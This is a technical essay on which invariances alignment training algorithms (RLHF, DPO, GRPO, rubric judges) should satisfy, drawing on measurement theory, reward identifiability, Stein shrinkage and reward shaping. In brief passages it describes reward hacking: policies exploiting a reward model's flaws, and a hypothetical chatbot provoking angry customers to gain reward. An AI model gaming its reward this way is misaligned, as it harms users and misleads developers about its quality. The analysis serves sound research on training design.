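# Which invariances an alignment training algorithm should be required to satisfy

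## Training from feedback, and what it means for training to be invariant

An alignment training algorithm takes a starting language model and feedback on its responses, and returns a new model. The feedback may consist of comparisons between responses, numerical scores or written criteria. The algorithm is invariant to a change in the feedback if the resulting model stays the same. Some invariances look plainly desirable. For example, it would be odd if a chatbot became more cautious because its annotators had scored answers from 1 to 11 instead of from 0 to 10. Others are doubtful, because the algorithm may ignore a difference that the annotators meant to convey. Distinguishing the two kinds requires some knowledge of how the training works.

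### From comparisons to a new model

A pretrained language model continues text, so developers first fine-tune it on example conversations to make it answer a question instead of adding more questions. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) builds on that fine-tuned model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025; revised November 2026) describes three steps: training a model that can follow instructions, collecting preference data and fitting a reward model to them, and optimizing the language model against the reward model's scores.

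To collect the preferences, developers sample several responses to each prompt and ask annotators to rank them. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a survey (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024), describes four to nine responses as typical. A ranking of nine gives 36 pairwise comparisons. Feedback can also come from automated sources, and *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025) lists other language models, fixed rules and tools such as compilers.

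Comparisons become scores through the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired choices. It assumes that each response y to a prompt x has a hidden score r(x, y), and that only the difference between two scores affects the choice:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))))

Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A response that scores one point higher than the other wins about 73% of comparisons, and one that scores two points higher wins about 88%. The reward model is a neural network that computes r, and fitting it means adjusting its parameters to make the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible.

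The last step changes the language model itself, here called the policy and written π: a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. Training seeks the policy that maximizes

expected reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π_ref is the reference model, usually the starting model. The KL term is the average, over responses drawn from π, of log(π/π_ref). It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they part, and β sets its price. The penalty is there because the reward model is only a stand-in for human judgment, and a policy free to chase its scores tends to find text that scores well and reads badly.

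For a single prompt this problem has an exact solution:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of the numerators over all possible responses, so the probabilities add up to one. To see why this policy maximizes the objective, let π_opt be the right-hand side. The objective then equals β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_opt). Only the second term depends on π, and it reaches its maximum of zero when π equals π_opt.

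Take three responses that the reference model finds equally likely, with rewards 1, 0 and −1, and set β = 1.

| Response | Reward | Reference probability | exp(r/β) | Optimal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.333 | 2.718 | 0.665 |
| B | 0 | 0.333 | 1.000 | 0.245 |
| C | −1 | 0.333 | 0.368 | 0.090 |

The optimum favors A but still gives the other answers some probability. Its expected reward is 0.575 and its KL penalty is 0.266, for a net value of 0.309. Staying at the reference model would give 0, and always answering A would give −0.099, because the penalty for such a narrow policy exceeds the reward. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, interpret the formula as pooling two opinions by taking a weighted geometric average of the reference model's distribution and the one the rewards imply.

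Direct preference optimization (DPO) targets the same optimum without a separate reward model. Solving the formula for the reward gives r = β log(π/π_ref) + β log Z(x). Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real language model, because it sums over every possible text, but it is the same for all responses to a prompt, so it cancels when two of their rewards are subtracted. In the example, log(π/π_ref) is 0.691 for A, −0.309 for B and −1.309 for C, one point apart, just as the rewards are. DPO therefore replaces the reward in the Bradley–Terry formula with β log(π/π_ref) and trains the policy directly on the comparisons. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) notes that the equivalence with RLHF assumes exact optimization, which a real run only approaches.

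Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples a group of responses to one prompt and gives each an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Because of the division, multiplying all the rewards by the same positive number leaves the advantages unchanged. For rewards of 1, 0 and −1, the advantages are 1.22, 0 and −1.22. Training then raises or lowers the probability of every token in a response according to that response's advantage. The group mean replaces the extra network that proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older standard method, trains to predict how well a response will do. Developers vary this recipe. According to Wang and colleagues, training for the open model OLMo 3 omits both the KL penalty and the division by the standard deviation, while training for Mistral's Magistral omits the penalty and computes the standard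 deviation over a whole batch.

In many current systems the scores come from a judge, a language model that grades responses against a rubric of written criteria. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the reward as a weighted sum of the criterion scores. In the simplest version, which *RubricArmor* (2026) uses, the judge marks each criterion pass or fail and all count equally, so a response that meets four criteria out of five scores 0.8. Developers can use the result as the reward in GRPO or in KL-penalized training, or convert it into preferences for DPO. Either way, the feedback now includes prose as well as numbers, and a change in the feedback may be a change in either. Shan and Shao warn that a rubric's wording and formatting can affect the scores.

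### Defining invariance, exact and approximate

We can treat the algorithm as a function A that takes feedback F and a starting model π₀ and returns a policy A(F, π₀). Let t be a change to the feedback, such as adding 1 to every score. The algorithm is invariant to t if A(t(F), π₀) = A(F, π₀) for all feedback and starting models in question. Training involves random sampling, so this equality is between distributions over policies. Training on F and training on t(F) must be equally likely to produce any given policy, though two particular runs will differ.

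An equivalent definition of invariance groups the inputs instead of specifying a change to them. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, put two reward functions in the same class whenever a given computation produces the same output for both. The classes therefore show exactly which differences between reward functions don't affect its output.

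Equivariance means that when the input changes, the output changes correspondingly. If we swap the rewards of A and C in the table, their optimal probabilities swap too, because the reference model assigns the two responses equal probability. If it didn't, we would have to swap its probabilities as well, so a claim of equivariance should state whether the change applies to the reference model.

Exact equality is rare in practice. Approximate invariance requires only that the output change little, by some measure of distance. Suppose a small edit to the feedback raises A's reward from 1 to 1.1. The optimal probabilities become 0.687, 0.229 and 0.084, and the KL divergence from the old policy to the new one is about 0.001. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar measure for classifiers, averaging the KL divergence between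 a network's outputs on original and changed inputs.

However, an average can hide a bad case. If one paraphrase out of a hundred makes a model stop refusing, the average over all hundred may still look excellent. Tahmasebi and Weber (2025), in *Achieving Approximate Symmetry Is Exponentially Easier than Exact Symmetry*, distinguish a weak form of approximate symmetry, in which the output is close to symmetric on average over the changes, from a strong form, in which it is close for each change. In their setting the gap is modest, because a method that meets the weak condition with tolerance ε also meets the strong one with tolerance 4ε. But their changes form a finite group, meaning that any two combine into another change in the set and every change has an inverse in the set. An arbitrary collection of paraphrases lacks this structure, so the guarantee does not carry over.

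Invariance alone is also easy to achieve. An algorithm that discards the feedback and returns the starting model is invariant to every change in the feedback, but it is useless. Any proposed invariance requirement therefore includes a second condition, usually unstated, about which differences must still have an effect.

Researchers disagree about which inputs the requirement should cover. *InSPO* (2025) argues that the optimal policy should not depend on the reference model or on the function that converts preference probabilities into the quantity to be maximized. The standard optimum does depend on the reference model. If the reference probabilities in the example were 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, the optimum would give C a probability of 0.229 and B only 0.207, although B has the higher reward. *InSPO* objects that this makes the supposedly optimal behavior relative to an arbitrary starting point.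 An argument for keeping the dependence is that the reference model contains nearly everything the system has learned about writing sensible text, and the feedback covers only a small part of that.

### What is invariant: the algorithm, the reward model or the answers

The word "invariance" is applied to the training algorithm, the reward model and the trained model. A training algorithm is invariant to a change in the feedback if the trained policy stays the same. A reward model is invariant to a change in the prompt or response it scores if the score stays the same. A trained model is invariant to a change in a user's prompt if its answers stay the same.

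None of these properties guarantees the others. *On the non-universality of deep learning* (Abbe and Boix-Adserà, 2022) gives an example from outside alignment. An ordinary fully connected network is not invariant to rotations of its input. But if its initial weights are drawn from a Gaussian distribution, training it by stochastic gradient descent is equivariant to rotations, meaning that applying the same rotation to all the training and test inputs leaves the distribution of its predictions unchanged.

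Similarly, a policy can inherit a bias toward one wording from the reference model even when the reward model has no such bias. Suppose the reward model gives the same score to two wordings of an answer, and the reference model produces the first three times as often as the second. The closed-form optimum multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, so the ratio stays at three to one.

Variation in a trained model's answers is also ambiguous evidence. *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (2026) studies changes to a prompt that do not affect the payoffs of the available actions. If one action is best, a model that always maximizes the payoff must choose it under every version of the prompt, so inconsistency is a fault. If several actions tie for best, the model can switch among them without losing anything. Consistency is weak evidence that a model is choosing well,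 since it could make the same mistake under every version.

One reliable way to make training invariant is to build the invariance into the network. *To Augment or Not to Augment?*, a 2025 paper on symmetric networks, proves that if a network has a symmetry by construction and the loss respects it, gradient descent makes the same update whichever version of each data point it receives. Training a reward model built to score all rewordings alike would therefore give the same result on original and reworded comparisons. The paper also points out that this discards any information in the choice of version. If correct answers tend to be carefully phrased, such a reward model cannot use the phrasing to help identify them.

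### The same result at which level?

"The same result" can refer to the ideal optimum of the objective, a single update of the model's parameters, or the policy at the end of a run. An algorithm can be invariant in one of these senses but not in another.

REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, changes the log-probability of each sampled response in proportion to its reward. Adding 5 to every reward leaves the optimum unchanged, because the factor exp(5/β) appears in every numerator and cancels. Wang and colleagues show that the average update is also unchanged. Individual updates do change, because a sampled response whose reward rises from −1 to 4 is made more likely instead of less likely. Over a finite number of steps, training with the original rewards and training with the shifted rewards can therefore produce different policies.

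Conversely, training can fail to be invariant even when each update is. GRPO subtracts the group mean, so adding 5 to every reward doesn't change any update. But if the engineers stop training once the average reward passes a fixed threshold, the run with the larger rewards stops sooner and returns a different model.

*Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* (2020) sketches an argument by induction that connects these levels for gradient training. If every step has a symmetry and the initialization is suitable, the whole training run has that symmetry. Equivariance places a strict condition on the initialization. The rotation result above needs Gaussian starting weights, but alignment training starts from one particular pretrained model. Invariance to a change in the feedback is easier to achieve, because the runs with the original and altered feedback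 start from the same model. If their updates are identical, the models stay identical as long as nothing else in the procedure depends on the altered feedback.

That proviso matters more as training recipes grow longer. Lambert describes how several recent developers train specialist models separately and then distill their skills into a single model. Kimi K3 uses nine specialists, and DeepSeek V4 uses more than ten. Skalse and colleagues prove that anything that can be computed from an object inherits its invariances. If a reward model is invariant to some change in the comparisons, then so is every later stage that uses the comparisons only through that reward model. The guarantee doesn't cover a stage that uses the raw comparisons again, for instance to filter prompts.

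The ideal optimum depends on the training algorithm. Vojnovic and Yun derived GRPO's stationary policies and found that they do not follow the exponential formula. GRPO's penalty behaves like a KL divergence with the two models' roles reversed, and its advantages depend on the rest of the group. A proof about the RLHF optimum therefore may not hold for GRPO. Without a KL penalty, the formula does not apply. The optimum then puts all its probability on the highest-scoring responses, and how close a run gets to it depends largely on when training stops.

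### Ways to obtain an invariance

Choosing an objective that doesn't depend on an unwanted difference makes training exactly invariant to it, with no extra computation. For example, the Bradley–Terry loss depends only on differences between rewards, so adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the loss. This method works only for changes that someone can express algebraically.

Another way to make training invariant is to convert every input to a standard form before using it. A developer might strip the formatting from responses or sort a list of options alphabetically. This also gives exact invariance, provided that all equivalent inputs reach the same form. However, a small edit to an input can change its standard form a lot. For example, correcting one letter of an option can move it to a different place in the sorted list.

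Averaging gives invariance without choosing one version as the standard. A judge can score a response under every ordering of the rubric's criteria, and the mean of those scores cannot depend on the order. But five criteria have 120 orderings, and ten have more than 3.6 million. Tahmasebi and Weber prove that, under mild conditions, exact symmetry by averaging requires a number of evaluations proportional to the number of transformations, while approximate symmetry requires only about the logarithm of that number. In their example with 100 rotations of a two-dimensional function, averaging over five random rotations gives a good approximation. *Frame Averaging for Invariant and Equivariant Network Design* (2021) shows that averaging over a small subset, chosen for each input, sometimes gives exact invariance. When the transformation is adding a constant, the subset has one member, and averaging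 is the same as converting the input to a standard form, much as GRPO does when it subtracts the group mean.

Developers can also add changed copies of examples to the training data and keep the original labels. *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* (2022) calls this by far the most common method in deep learning, apart from a few symmetries built into standard layers. It requires only changed examples and no algebra, but with finitely many copies it yields approximate invariance at best. The quality of the approximation depends on the change. Santos-Escriche and colleagues trained a small transformer to classify three-dimensional shapes. It learned to ignore shifts and rescalings from few copies, and rotations from somewhat more. Distortions that alter angles remained harder even with many copies. On one of the two datasets, combinations of changes that the network handled well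 individually also remained harder. These experiments used point clouds, so they cannot establish whether invariance to paraphrase is easy or hard to learn.

Finally, a developer can add a term to the loss that penalizes differences between the model's outputs on an original and its changed version, such as different scores for a response and its paraphrase. The penalty's weight controls the tradeoff between accuracy and consistency. Like added copies, the penalty applies only to examples in the training set, so the developer has to test whether the model is consistent on other examples.

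## When ignoring a difference becomes a requirement: measurement and identifiability

Developers can make training ignore almost any difference in the feedback, so they need a way to decide which differences it should ignore. The best-developed argument about this comes from measurement theory, the study of how numbers represent things such as weight, temperature or preference. Some features of a set of scores reflect only the choice of numbers, not what the scores measure. If training responds to those features, its result is to that extent arbitrary.

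### Scale types and meaningful statements

Measurement theory owes much to a dispute over whether human sensation can be measured. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science debated the question for seven years, and its 19 members never agreed. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, answered that measurement is the assignment of numerals to things according to rules, and that different rules produce different kinds of scale. These kinds differ in their admissible transformations, which are the changes one can make to the numbers while they still represent what was measured. Stevens described four kinds of scale, namely nominal, ordinal, interval and ratio. Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, also discussed difference and absolute scales.

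| Scale | Admissible transformations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Any relabeling that keeps different things different | Numbers on football shirts |
| Ordinal | Any change that keeps the order | Hardness of minerals |
| Interval | Multiplying by a positive constant and adding a constant | Temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit |
| Difference | Adding a constant | Logarithm of a weight |
| Ratio | Multiplying by a positive constant | Weight, length |
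| Absolute | None | Number of people in a room |

Suppes and Zinnes turned the classification into a test, under which a numerical statement is meaningful if and only if no admissible transformation changes whether it is true. Suppose yesterday's high was 100°F and today's is 110°F. The ratio is 1.10, but in Celsius the highs are 37.8 and 43.3, and the ratio is 1.15. The claim that today is 1.10 times as hot as yesterday therefore depends on the temperature scale. Ratios of temperature differences are the same on both scales. If the highs on three successive days are 60, 79 and 99°F, the first rise is 0.95 times the second, and the ratio is also 0.95 in Celsius.

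The test applies to whole statements, not single operations. It is meaningless to say that the high temperatures on two days add up to more than the high on a third, because whether this is true can depend on the temperature scale. But it is meaningful to say that the mean high was greater in January than in February, even though calculating a mean requires addition.

Annotators' grades can fail the test in the same way. Suppose three annotators grade responses from 1 to 5, and only the order of the grades is meaningful. Response A gets 3, 3 and 3, while response B gets 1, 1 and 5, so A has the higher mean, 3 against 2.33. If the developer had used 9 instead of 5 for the top grade, the order of the grades would be the same, but B would have the higher mean, 3.67. An algorithm that rewards the mean would therefore rank A or B higher depending on the number chosen for the top grade. The median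 favors A either way.

Feedback numbers represent facts such as which responses the annotators prefer. Other numbers would represent the same facts equally well, and nothing about the annotators or the responses favors one coding over another. If two such codings lead to different models, the difference comes from the choice of coding. The developer wants the model to reflect the annotators' judgments, so the argument concludes that training should give the same result under every admissible coding.

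The last step goes beyond Suppes and Zinnes, whose definition concerns statements, because a model is neither true nor false. But a statement about a model, such as "training on these grades makes the model prefer A to B", can be true under one coding and false under another. Training also depends on an arbitrary random seed, but the seed doesn't favor a particular outcome over many runs, whereas a coding that inflates the top grade pushes every run in the same direction.

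### What comparisons determine about rewards

Applying the argument to comparisons requires knowing their scale type, which Suppes and Zinnes worked out for the Bradley–Terry model. They start from the frequency with which people choose one item over another. The odds of a over b are the frequency of choosing a divided by the frequency of choosing b. The model fits exactly when the odds multiply:

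odds(a over c) = odds(a over b) × odds(b over c)

For example, if annotators choose A over B 75% of the time, the odds are 3. If they choose B over C two thirds of the time, the odds are 2. They must then choose A over C with odds of 3 × 2 = 6, or about 86% of the time.

When the odds multiply in this way, each item has a positive strength v, and the probability of choosing a over b is v(a)/(v(a) + v(b)). We can give one item any positive strength and use the odds to calculate the rest. If C has strength 1, then B has strength 2 and A has strength 6. Setting C to 10 instead changes B to 20 and A to 60 but predicts the same choices. The strengths therefore lie on a ratio scale.

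The reward in the Bradley–Terry model is the logarithm of the strength, so multiplying every strength by a constant adds a constant to every reward. The two sets of strengths give rewards of 1.79, 0.69 and 0, and 4.09, 3.00 and 2.30, respectively. Rewards therefore lie on a difference scale, where adding a constant to all of them is admissible. The constant can differ from prompt to prompt if annotators compare only responses to the same prompt.

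Doubling the rewards is not admissible on this account, because it would raise the odds of A over B from 3:1 to 9:1. Annotators should then choose A 90% of the time instead of 75%, and enough comparisons would show which figure is right. The annotators' inconsistency therefore determines the size of one reward point.

That makes it an odd unit for the quality of a response. If the same annotators had more time and became more consistent, the odds of A over B might rise from 3 to 9, and the reward gap would double although neither response had changed. Suppes and Zinnes discuss a version of the model that allows for this by raising every strength to an arbitrary positive power k. The same frequencies then determine the rewards only up to adding a constant and multiplying by a positive one, which is an interval scale. The same choice arises in Thurstone's older model of comparisons, which uses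 a normal curve instead of a logistic one. That model gives a difference scale if the spread of the curve is fixed and an interval scale otherwise.

Suppes and Zinnes see no mathematical reason to prefer one version, but they say an extra parameter such as k needs "very strong psychological arguments". The carefulness of annotators is a plausible candidate for such an argument. So measurement theory alone cannot settle whether training should ignore the multiplication of rewards. Multiplying rewards changes the facts they represent if those facts are choice frequencies, but it may not if rewards represent quality and carefulness is a separate matter.

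### When an ambiguity does no harm

A related argument concerns how much feedback can reveal about an unknown reward function. Skalse and colleagues treat a data source as a function f that takes the true reward R and returns the data R would produce with unlimited sampling. A learner can at best find some reward R′ for which f(R′) = f(R). The invariance partition of f groups together all rewards that produce the same data.

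Whatever the developer computes from the reward, such as a policy, is another function g, with an invariance partition of its own. The application g tolerates the ambiguity of the data source f if, for every pair of rewards,

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

The earlier example had three equally likely responses with rewards of 1, 0 and −1. Let f be noisy Bradley–Terry choices between them, and let g be the KL-penalized optimum with β = 1. Adding a constant to all three rewards doesn't change the choice frequencies, so the reward model could learn any constant. The optimum doesn't change either, so g tolerates this ambiguity.

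Now suppose the annotators always choose the response with the higher reward. Their choices then depend only on the order of the rewards. Rewards of 1, 0.9 and −1 would produce the same data as 1, 0 and −1, but the optimal probabilities would be 0.490, 0.444 and 0.066 instead of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. B's probability is almost twice as high in the first case, and more comparisons could not establish which policy is right. If the developer only wants to pick the best response, however, the same data are sufficient, so tolerance depends on the use as well as on the data.

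Skalse and colleagues prove that noisy comparisons of this kind are less ambiguous than noiseless ones, because how often annotators make mistakes depends on the size of the gap. But if annotators click the wrong button 10% of the time regardless of the gap, their choices again reveal only the order.

If the application does not tolerate an ambiguity, the developer could either choose an algorithm that uses only the order or collect feedback that resolves the ambiguity. In the example, annotators could say whether they would rather have B for certain or an even chance of A or C. They should be indifferent if the rewards are 1, 0 and −1, but prefer B if they are 1, 0.9 and −1. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two data sources reduces the ambiguity whenever each reveals something that the other leaves open.

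A difference between rewards that can be ignored in training may also matter when circumstances change. Suppose an agent's action leads to one of two outcomes with equal probability, and the feedback reveals only that the action's average reward is zero. The outcomes could be worth 0 each, or 10 and −10, and this makes no difference in training. But if the action always leads to the second outcome after deployment, it could be worth either 0 or −10. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that when feedback reveals only such averages, rewards that were interchangeable in training can assign any value to an action whose consequences have changed. In tasks with several steps, comparisons can also fail to distinguish rewards that differ by potential shaping, which moves reward between steps without changing which policies are best.

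These theorems assume unlimited data and annotators who follow the model exactly, and neither assumption holds in practice. For instance, if A wins all ten of its comparisons with B, the Bradley–Terry fit pushes the gap between their scores toward infinity, so the learned gap depends on when training stops or on an added penalty.

### Lord's football numbers

The measurement argument assumes that a conclusion is arbitrary if changing the coding would change the conclusion. Stevens was already somewhat relaxed about this. Strictly speaking, nobody should calculate the mean of ordinal data, but he conceded that this "illegal" practice often leads to fruitful results. He attributed the error to unequal intervals between successive points on the scale.

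Lord (1953) went further in *On the Statistical Treatment of Football Numbers*, which tells the story of a retired professor who sells cloth numbers to football players from a vending machine. The numbers serve only to tell players apart, so they form a nominal scale. The freshmen complain that the 1,600 numbers they bought are too low, and the professor hears that someone has tampered with the machine. A statistician calculates that the numbers originally put in the machine have a mean of 54.3 and a standard deviation of 16.0, while the freshmen's have a mean of 50.3. The standard error for a random sample of 1,600 is 0.4, so the freshmen's mean is ten standard errors too low. Whatever the distribution of the numbers, the probability of such a gap in a random sample is below 1%. The professor protests that nobody can add or multiply football numbers, and the statistician replies that the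 arithmetic works the same way whatever the numbers represent.

The professor then draws more than a billion random samples, and only two have means as far from 54.3 as the freshmen's. The statistician's conclusion is useful, but it depends on a mean, and relabeling the numbers could have made the difference disappear. Opponents of Stevens's rules cited the story for decades.

Zand Scholten and Borsboom (2009), in *A reanalysis of Lord's statistical treatment of football numbers*, point out that the conclusion is about the machine, not the players. The numbers are nominal when used to name players, but they also measure the machine's bias toward low numbers. Mixing the output of two machines in equal shares gives a mean halfway between theirs, and Zand Scholten and Borsboom use this to prove that the mean measures bias on an interval scale. Arbitrary relabeling is then no longer admissible,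 so the statistician did follow Stevens's rule. In a rarely cited 1954 follow-up, Lord accepted that an unambiguous conclusion about a merely ordinal property requires statistics that use only the order.

This reply saves the rule but makes it harder to apply, because the admissible transformations now depend on the question. A developer who suspects that a contractor has fabricated grades can reasonably compare mean grades, since the question is about the numbers the contractor wrote down. But training a model to maximize the mean grade treats the same numbers as measurements of quality. No one can tell from the scores alone which transformations are admissible. Zand Scholten and Borsboom admit that psychologists can almost never establish a scale type with certainty, and recommend that researchers commit to one and give plausible arguments for it. Developers who collect ratings of chatbot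 answers are in much the same position.

A conclusion can also survive every admissible transformation without being sensible. Suppes and Zinnes say in a footnote that their condition may be necessary but not sufficient. In *All you ever wanted to know about meaningfulness*, a review of a book by the psychologist Louis Narens, Suppes (2006) discusses the extreme case where the only admissible transformation leaves everything as it is, so every statement passes the test. For example, the number of users who clicked "thumbs up" is on an absolute scale, so measurement theory doesn't rule out using the raw total as a reward, even though that total depends on how many people saw the response.

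### What an invariance can cost

Ignoring a difference can also make estimates worse, even when the difference looks like a mere convention. The best-known example, from statistics, is estimating several unknown means from one noisy measurement of each. The obvious estimate of each mean is its measurement, so adding a constant to a measurement adds the same constant to the estimate. Statisticians call this translation invariance, although it is an equivariance in the sense used here. *Reversing the Stein Effect* (Perlman and Chaudhuri, 2012) notes that the obvious estimator is the best one with this property.

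In 1956, Stein proved that for three or more means some other estimators have a lower expected total squared error, whatever the true means are. He gave a geometric reason. Noise makes the list of measurements, considered as a vector, too long. With n measurements, it adds about n to the squared length when n is large, so it makes sense to shorten the vector. James and Stein published a simple way to do so in 1961. For k measurements with a variance of 1, their estimator multiplies each measurement's distance from some chosen point by

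1 − (k − 2)/S

where S is the sum of the squared distances. Shrinking measurements of 1, 2 and 3 toward zero gives 0.93, 1.86 and 2.79. If we first add 10 to each measurement, then shrink, then subtract 10 again, we get 0.97, 1.97 and 2.97. The estimates depend on where the zero is.

The gain can be large. In *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and Its Generalizations*, Efron and Morris (1975) used the batting averages of 18 baseball players after their first 45 at-bats of the 1970 season to predict their averages for the rest of it. After a transformation to equalize the noise, the raw averages had a total squared error of 17.56 and the shrunken ones 5.01. Shrinkage improved the prediction for 15 of the players. One exception was the best hitter, Roberto Clemente, who batted .400 at first and .346 afterward, compared with a shrunken prediction of .290.

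In *The Philosophical Significance of Stein's Paradox*, Vassend, Sober and Fitelson show that shrinkage can give contradictory estimates depending on how a quantity is coded. Suppose we add the share of foreign cars in Chicago, which is unrelated to baseball and is 40% in some sample, to the baseball data. Shrinking toward the overall average of about 27% gives an estimate below 40%. If we had instead recorded the share of domestic cars, 60%, shrinkage would have given an estimate below 60%, which implies that more than 40% of cars are foreign. Yet either coding lowers the expected total error. They conclude that anyone who cares most about total accuracy often has to give up invariance, and they cite a theorem that extends the result to many other distributions and measures of error.

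Some statisticians would rather keep the invariance. According to Vassend and colleagues, Perlman and Chaudhuri think people should use shrinkage only when prior information singles out a point to shrink toward. In alignment training, the reference model is arguably such a point, and the KL penalty pulls the policy toward it. We cannot determine from the theorem about means whether the benefit justifies the dependence on the starting model.

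How much accuracy is lost also depends on how broad the requirement is. Efron and Morris shrank the players' averages toward the mean of all 18, so adding the same constant to every (transformed) measurement adds it to every estimate and changes nothing else. Their estimator violates the requirement only if the constants differ between players. Requiring equivariance only for a common constant would have allowed the full improvement in accuracy. It is therefore worth checking that an argument for an invariance supports every change the requirement covers.

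### Other grounds, and what to ask of each candidate

Some reasons for requiring an invariance are unrelated to measurement. One is fairness. Two annotators with the same opinions should perhaps have the same influence even if one uses more extreme scores, although it is hard to establish that their opinions are equally strong. Another is resistance to manipulation. If more extreme scores give annotators more influence, they have a reason to exaggerate, so a developer might ignore the size of the scores even if honest scores would be informative. Invariance can also improve generalization. A reward model that ignores formatting doesn't have to learn separately for each format that the same answer is good. A developer can test whether this helps by evaluating the model on formats absent from the training data.

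For any candidate, we should first ask whether the change preserves everything that matters. Moving a scale from 0–10 to 1–11 does, but a paraphrase of a medical answer might drop a warning. We should then ask whether the difference could be detected from the data. Bradley–Terry comparisons cannot reveal a constant added to all the rewards for a prompt, so any effect of the constant on the trained model comes from something other than the annotators' choices. They can reveal a doubling of the rewards, so ignoring it requires a further argument, such as that the doubling reflects how careful the annotators were and not how good the responses were. Finally, we should ask what we lose by ignoring the difference. We might lose nothing, or we might lose accuracy, as in the baseball example, or the distinction between a slight preference and a strong one.

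## Adding a constant to the reward

Bradley–Terry comparisons cannot identify a constant added to every reward, so any effect the constant has on the trained model seems arbitrary. Most alignment algorithms are unaffected by it in theory, but some are affected in practice, and for some kinds of feedback they should be.

### Three kinds of shift

The simplest shift adds one constant c to the reward of every response to every prompt. A more general shift adds c(x), which depends on the prompt x but not on the response. This happens, for instance, when one annotator grades all the medical answers, another grades all the coding answers, and the first is two points more generous.

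A third kind applies when each step of a response earns its own reward. Potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999, assigns a number Φ(s), called the potential, to every state s. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far. A step a that leads from s to s′ then earns

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. The potential is zero once the response ends. Take γ = 1 and a response of three steps, with a potential of 2 at the prompt, 5 after the first step, 1 after the second and 0 at the end. The added terms are 3, −4 and −1, which sum to −2. Each intermediate potential enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the potential of the prompt remains. Discounting doesn't spoil this, because both appearances of a potential carry the same weight. Over a whole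 response, then, shaping adds the per-prompt constant −Φ(x).

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) prove in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* that, for tasks without a fixed end, shaping preserves the ranking of all possible behaviors if and only if those behaviors share the same distribution of starting states. Shaping can therefore reverse a comparison between answers to two different prompts. This is harmless if the model can't influence which prompts it receives.

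In a conversation, adding a constant to the reward for certain replies can affect training. Suppose a developer trains a support chatbot on the total reward over a conversation and adds 1 to the reward for every reply to an angry customer. The chatbot could then get more reward by making customers angry. If the developer used potential shaping instead, the chatbot would lose any such gain by the end of the conversation.

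### Four derivations

The Bradley–Terry likelihood depends only on the difference between two rewards, so c(x) cancels. If annotators also compare answers to different prompts, only a constant common to all prompts cancels. Skalse and colleagues prove a version of this for noisy comparisons of complete trajectories, which leave shaping undetermined only if the potential is the same at every starting state. Comparisons of trajectory fragments determine even the constant, because one fragment can be empty and so earn exactly zero. Comparing a single step with an empty fragment therefore shows whether the step's reward is positive.

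The closed-form optimum doesn't change either, because the factor exp(c(x)/β) cancels just as exp(5/β) did earlier. Only the objective's value changes, rising by c(x) for each prompt. In the earlier example with rewards of 1, 0 and −1 and β = 1, response A's reward minus its log(π/π_ref) is 1 − 0.691 = 0.309, and B and C also give 0.309. Adding 5 to the rewards raises this difference to 5.309 for all three. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (Cao, Yuan and Xie, 2026) derives the general rule that at the optimum this difference is the same for every response the reference model can produce.

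DPO relies on both results. Two reward functions belong to the same class if they differ only by a function of the prompt. All members of a class predict the same choices between responses to a prompt and have the same optimal policy. Each class contains exactly one reward of the form β log(π/π_ref), the one for which Z(x) equals 1. In the example, this is the original reward minus 0.309. DPO can therefore use only rewards of this form and still represent any preferences that a Bradley–Terry reward could express. However, this form also fixes a constant for each prompt that doesn't come from the annotators' choices. A developer who used DPO's implied rewards to judge which of two prompts received the better answer would partly be measuring that constant.

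The fourth derivation concerns the policy gradient. A sampled response y contributes r(x, y) ∇log π(y|x) to the update, where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's parameters. Subtracting a baseline b(x) from the reward changes the expected update by −b(x) times

Σ π(y|x) ∇log π(y|x) = Σ ∇π(y|x) = ∇1 = 0

with the sums taken over all responses. Probabilities always add up to one, so no update can raise all of them together. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) gives the condition that the baseline must be independent of the response, given the prompt. GRPO's group mean breaks this condition, because each response contributes to its own baseline. But subtracting the mean of all G rewards gives exactly (G − 1)/G times the result of subtracting the mean of the other G − 1. In a group of eight, this only makes the update one eighth smaller.

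### When responses differ in length

Suppose a 10-token response has a reward of 5 and a 20-token response has a reward of 6. If the developer subtracts a constant 0.2 per token, the shorter response loses 2 and the longer one loses 4, so their rewards become 3 and 2 and the shorter one now ranks higher. With β = 1 and equal reference probabilities, the closed-form optimum makes the longer response 2.7 times as likely as the shorter one before the subtraction, and the shorter one 2.7 times as likely as the longer one after it.

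In a task that never ends, adding a constant c to the reward at each step is harmless because every behavior collects the same extra c + γc + γ²c + …, or c/(1 − γ). This is potential shaping with a potential of −c/(1 − γ) in every state. But a response ends, and the potential must be zero once it does, so adding a constant per token is not potential shaping.

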